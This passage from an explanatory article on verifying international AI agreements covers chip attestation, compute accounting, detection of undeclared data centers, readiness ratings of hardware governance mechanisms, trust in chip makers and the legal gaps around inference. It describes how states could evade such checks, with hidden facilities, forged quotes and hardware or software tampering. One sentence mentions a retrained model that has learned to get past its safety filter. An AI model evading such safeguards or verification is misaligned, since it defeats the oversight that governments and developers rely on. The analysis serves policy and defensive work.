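In MIRI's own review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), attestation has a narrower role, which is mainly to confirm that the model that inspectors test is the same one the host later trains further or deploys. This is the principle behind *Attestable Audits*, applied to two governments instead of a developer and an auditor. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests of this kind with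 Anthropic and OpenMined.

Scher and Thiergart instead rely on accounting to rule out large training runs. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors rerun part of the work, and the host shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A promising shortcut is to put the chips in groups of perhaps 128 and limit each group's connection to the outside, so that it is fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This needs no access to code, but it would not reveal which model a group was running.

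Scher and Thiergart also point out that inspectors with more physical access can often do without technology that isn't ready. Other planners seem to agree, since seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, which include both of these reviews, call for inspectors on site. Four include checks built into chips, four include external devices, and three include rerunning declared jobs. As a last resort, inspectors can have a monitored building's power cut, which works whatever the chips are doing.

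### Data centers that nobody declared

All of these checks apply only to data centers that inspectors know about. If the host hid another data center with 10,000 GPUs and used all of them for a banned training run, the run would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Attestation would not detect the run because undeclared machines send no quotes.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as AI training becomes more efficient, the search for hidden data centers will fail before the other parts of an agreement. They cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Many of the rest probably have known owners too, but about a million may be unaccounted for.

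A facility with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. One program that searches satellite images found every facility above that size in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. If a government hides its equipment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

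Chips that need regular approval from an authority could extend control to hidden sites, since they would soon stop working without it. This requirement would not affect older chips, and it would give the authority power over other countries' infrastructure, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### How close is the technology?

Two papers by the same researcher try to rate how ready the technology is. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed publications from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one person's reading of the literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

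For the September survey of inference mechanisms, Ansari used the same labels and checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more strictly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 if near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 if they didn't. Seven mechanisms are too few to make either figure precise.

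| Use of attestation | Paper | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Building on commercial protected hardware | April | Near-term |
| AI chips secure enough for governance | April | Needs research |
| Inference inside protected hardware | September | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| A certificate for every output | September | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |

Some of these ratings look slightly pessimistic. Ansari calls attested inference near-term because the four large companies don't offer it through their ordinary AI services, but smaller companies such as Tinfoil already sell it. The April paper's claim that protected mode can't span several GPUs comes from older sources, and Meta's WhatsApp service already checks groups of GPUs and the switches between them. Checking those groups is still far from attesting a training run on thousands of chips. The September survey rated mathematical proofs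 of inference as needing research, but Sable and FlashProve appeared two months later.

The survey found less protection against determined opponents. Ansari considered developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of capability. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate and the other three, including attested inference, offered only partial protection. Most of the mechanisms depend on a platform that cooperates, and a state can run its own. Attested inference offers some protection because even a state can't easily forge a signature, though it could try to compromise the signing keys or the system that checks the signatures.

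Attestation does better against someone who retrains an approved model to remove its safeguards, because the weights hash reveals the change even if the model has learned to get past the safety filter. Ansari rates attested inference as adequate here against an opponent of medium capability. The individual ratings call for some caution, though, because attested inference is rated adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against a weaker one, which is hard to explain.

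In the April paper, Ansari argues that chips used for governance don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses inspections and surveillance to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The argument partly assumes that even a state can't open and alter thousands of chips one by one, but the recent attacks on server memory weaken that point. If each server holds eight GPUs, a data center with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers, and fitting each with the $159 device described earlier would cost about $200,000. Inspectors could find such devices, but a software-only attack like Mior would leave no evidence for them to find.

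### Whose chips would both sides trust?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If Chinese inspectors checked an American data center, they would have to trust that none of these companies had certified extra keys that let the US government forge quotes. American inspectors checking the same chips in China would worry less about the keys, but China might fear that the chips contained hidden functions. If the chips were Chinese, the US might worry about forged quotes and hidden functions instead.

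Gloria Z considers trust in the hardware makers the biggest open problem and thinks that relying only on makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable. One remedy is to require signatures from several parties, much as Apple requires evidence from two vendors. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier chosen by both sides might also be able to take over the power to approve a chip's system software from its maker.

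Another remedy is open hardware, whose designs anyone can study. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the small security component that attestation relies on, and products such as Chromebooks already use some open designs. Gloria Z hopes that rivals will share this component as they already share encryption software and the Linux kernel, which they use because all of them can inspect them.

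A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to take finished chips apart, scan them and compare the circuits with the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Once this method works, inspectors could limit the cost by checking a random sample. If 1% of the chips had been altered, opening about 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, the inspection would destroy $9 million worth of chips. If the factory had put the same flaw in every chip, opening one would be enough, provided that the scan could reveal the flaw.

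The keys are a separate problem, because a company could make a chip that works exactly as claimed and still keep a copy of its secret key. A physically unclonable function avoids this by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip, so the maker doesn't have to supply one. Ansari reports that the technique needs more research before anyone can rely on it to identify AI chips.

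It may be easier to leave the AI chip unchanged and put a small, open security processor beside it in a tamper-proof case. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. By April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had built the leading design.

Delay matters because governments can demand new features most easily while few companies make advanced chips. Ansari expects that advantage to end between 2032 and 2036. He cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035, which leaves little or no margin.

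### Does any law require it?

Existing rules that use computing thresholds apply to training. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Britain's approach is voluntary. None of the three approaches covers inference, according to Ansari's September survey. Ansari also writes that no regulatory framework yet exists for compelling privacy-preserving attestation of inference. The marking laws described earlier don't provide one.

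Leaving inference out matters more as models use more of their computation after training. A developer can get better answers from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in one model but only 10²⁴ in another that uses extra computation when it runs. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold.

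A national regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector, since it can enter buildings, demand records and prosecute people who lie. Ansari thinks that within two or three years companies could adapt hardware they already use to comply with a rule requiring attested inference. The rule would cover companies that operate or sell in the country, but not open-weight models that people run on their own computers. It could also spare the regulator from reading users' questions, a practice that Ansari compares to surveilling private communications and that privacy law may not allow.

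Companies could adopt attestation without a law, but Ansari's papers disagree about how well that would work. The April paper lists attestation among the mechanisms that suit voluntary self-regulation. The September survey rates it as incompatible with self-regulation because the industry has no independent body to check the evidence, though creating one would change that rating. The April view fits the market better, since Apple and Tinfoil already publish what customers need to check their servers. A government would still want an independent verifier, because few customers have any reason to look for workloads that a company left out of attestation.
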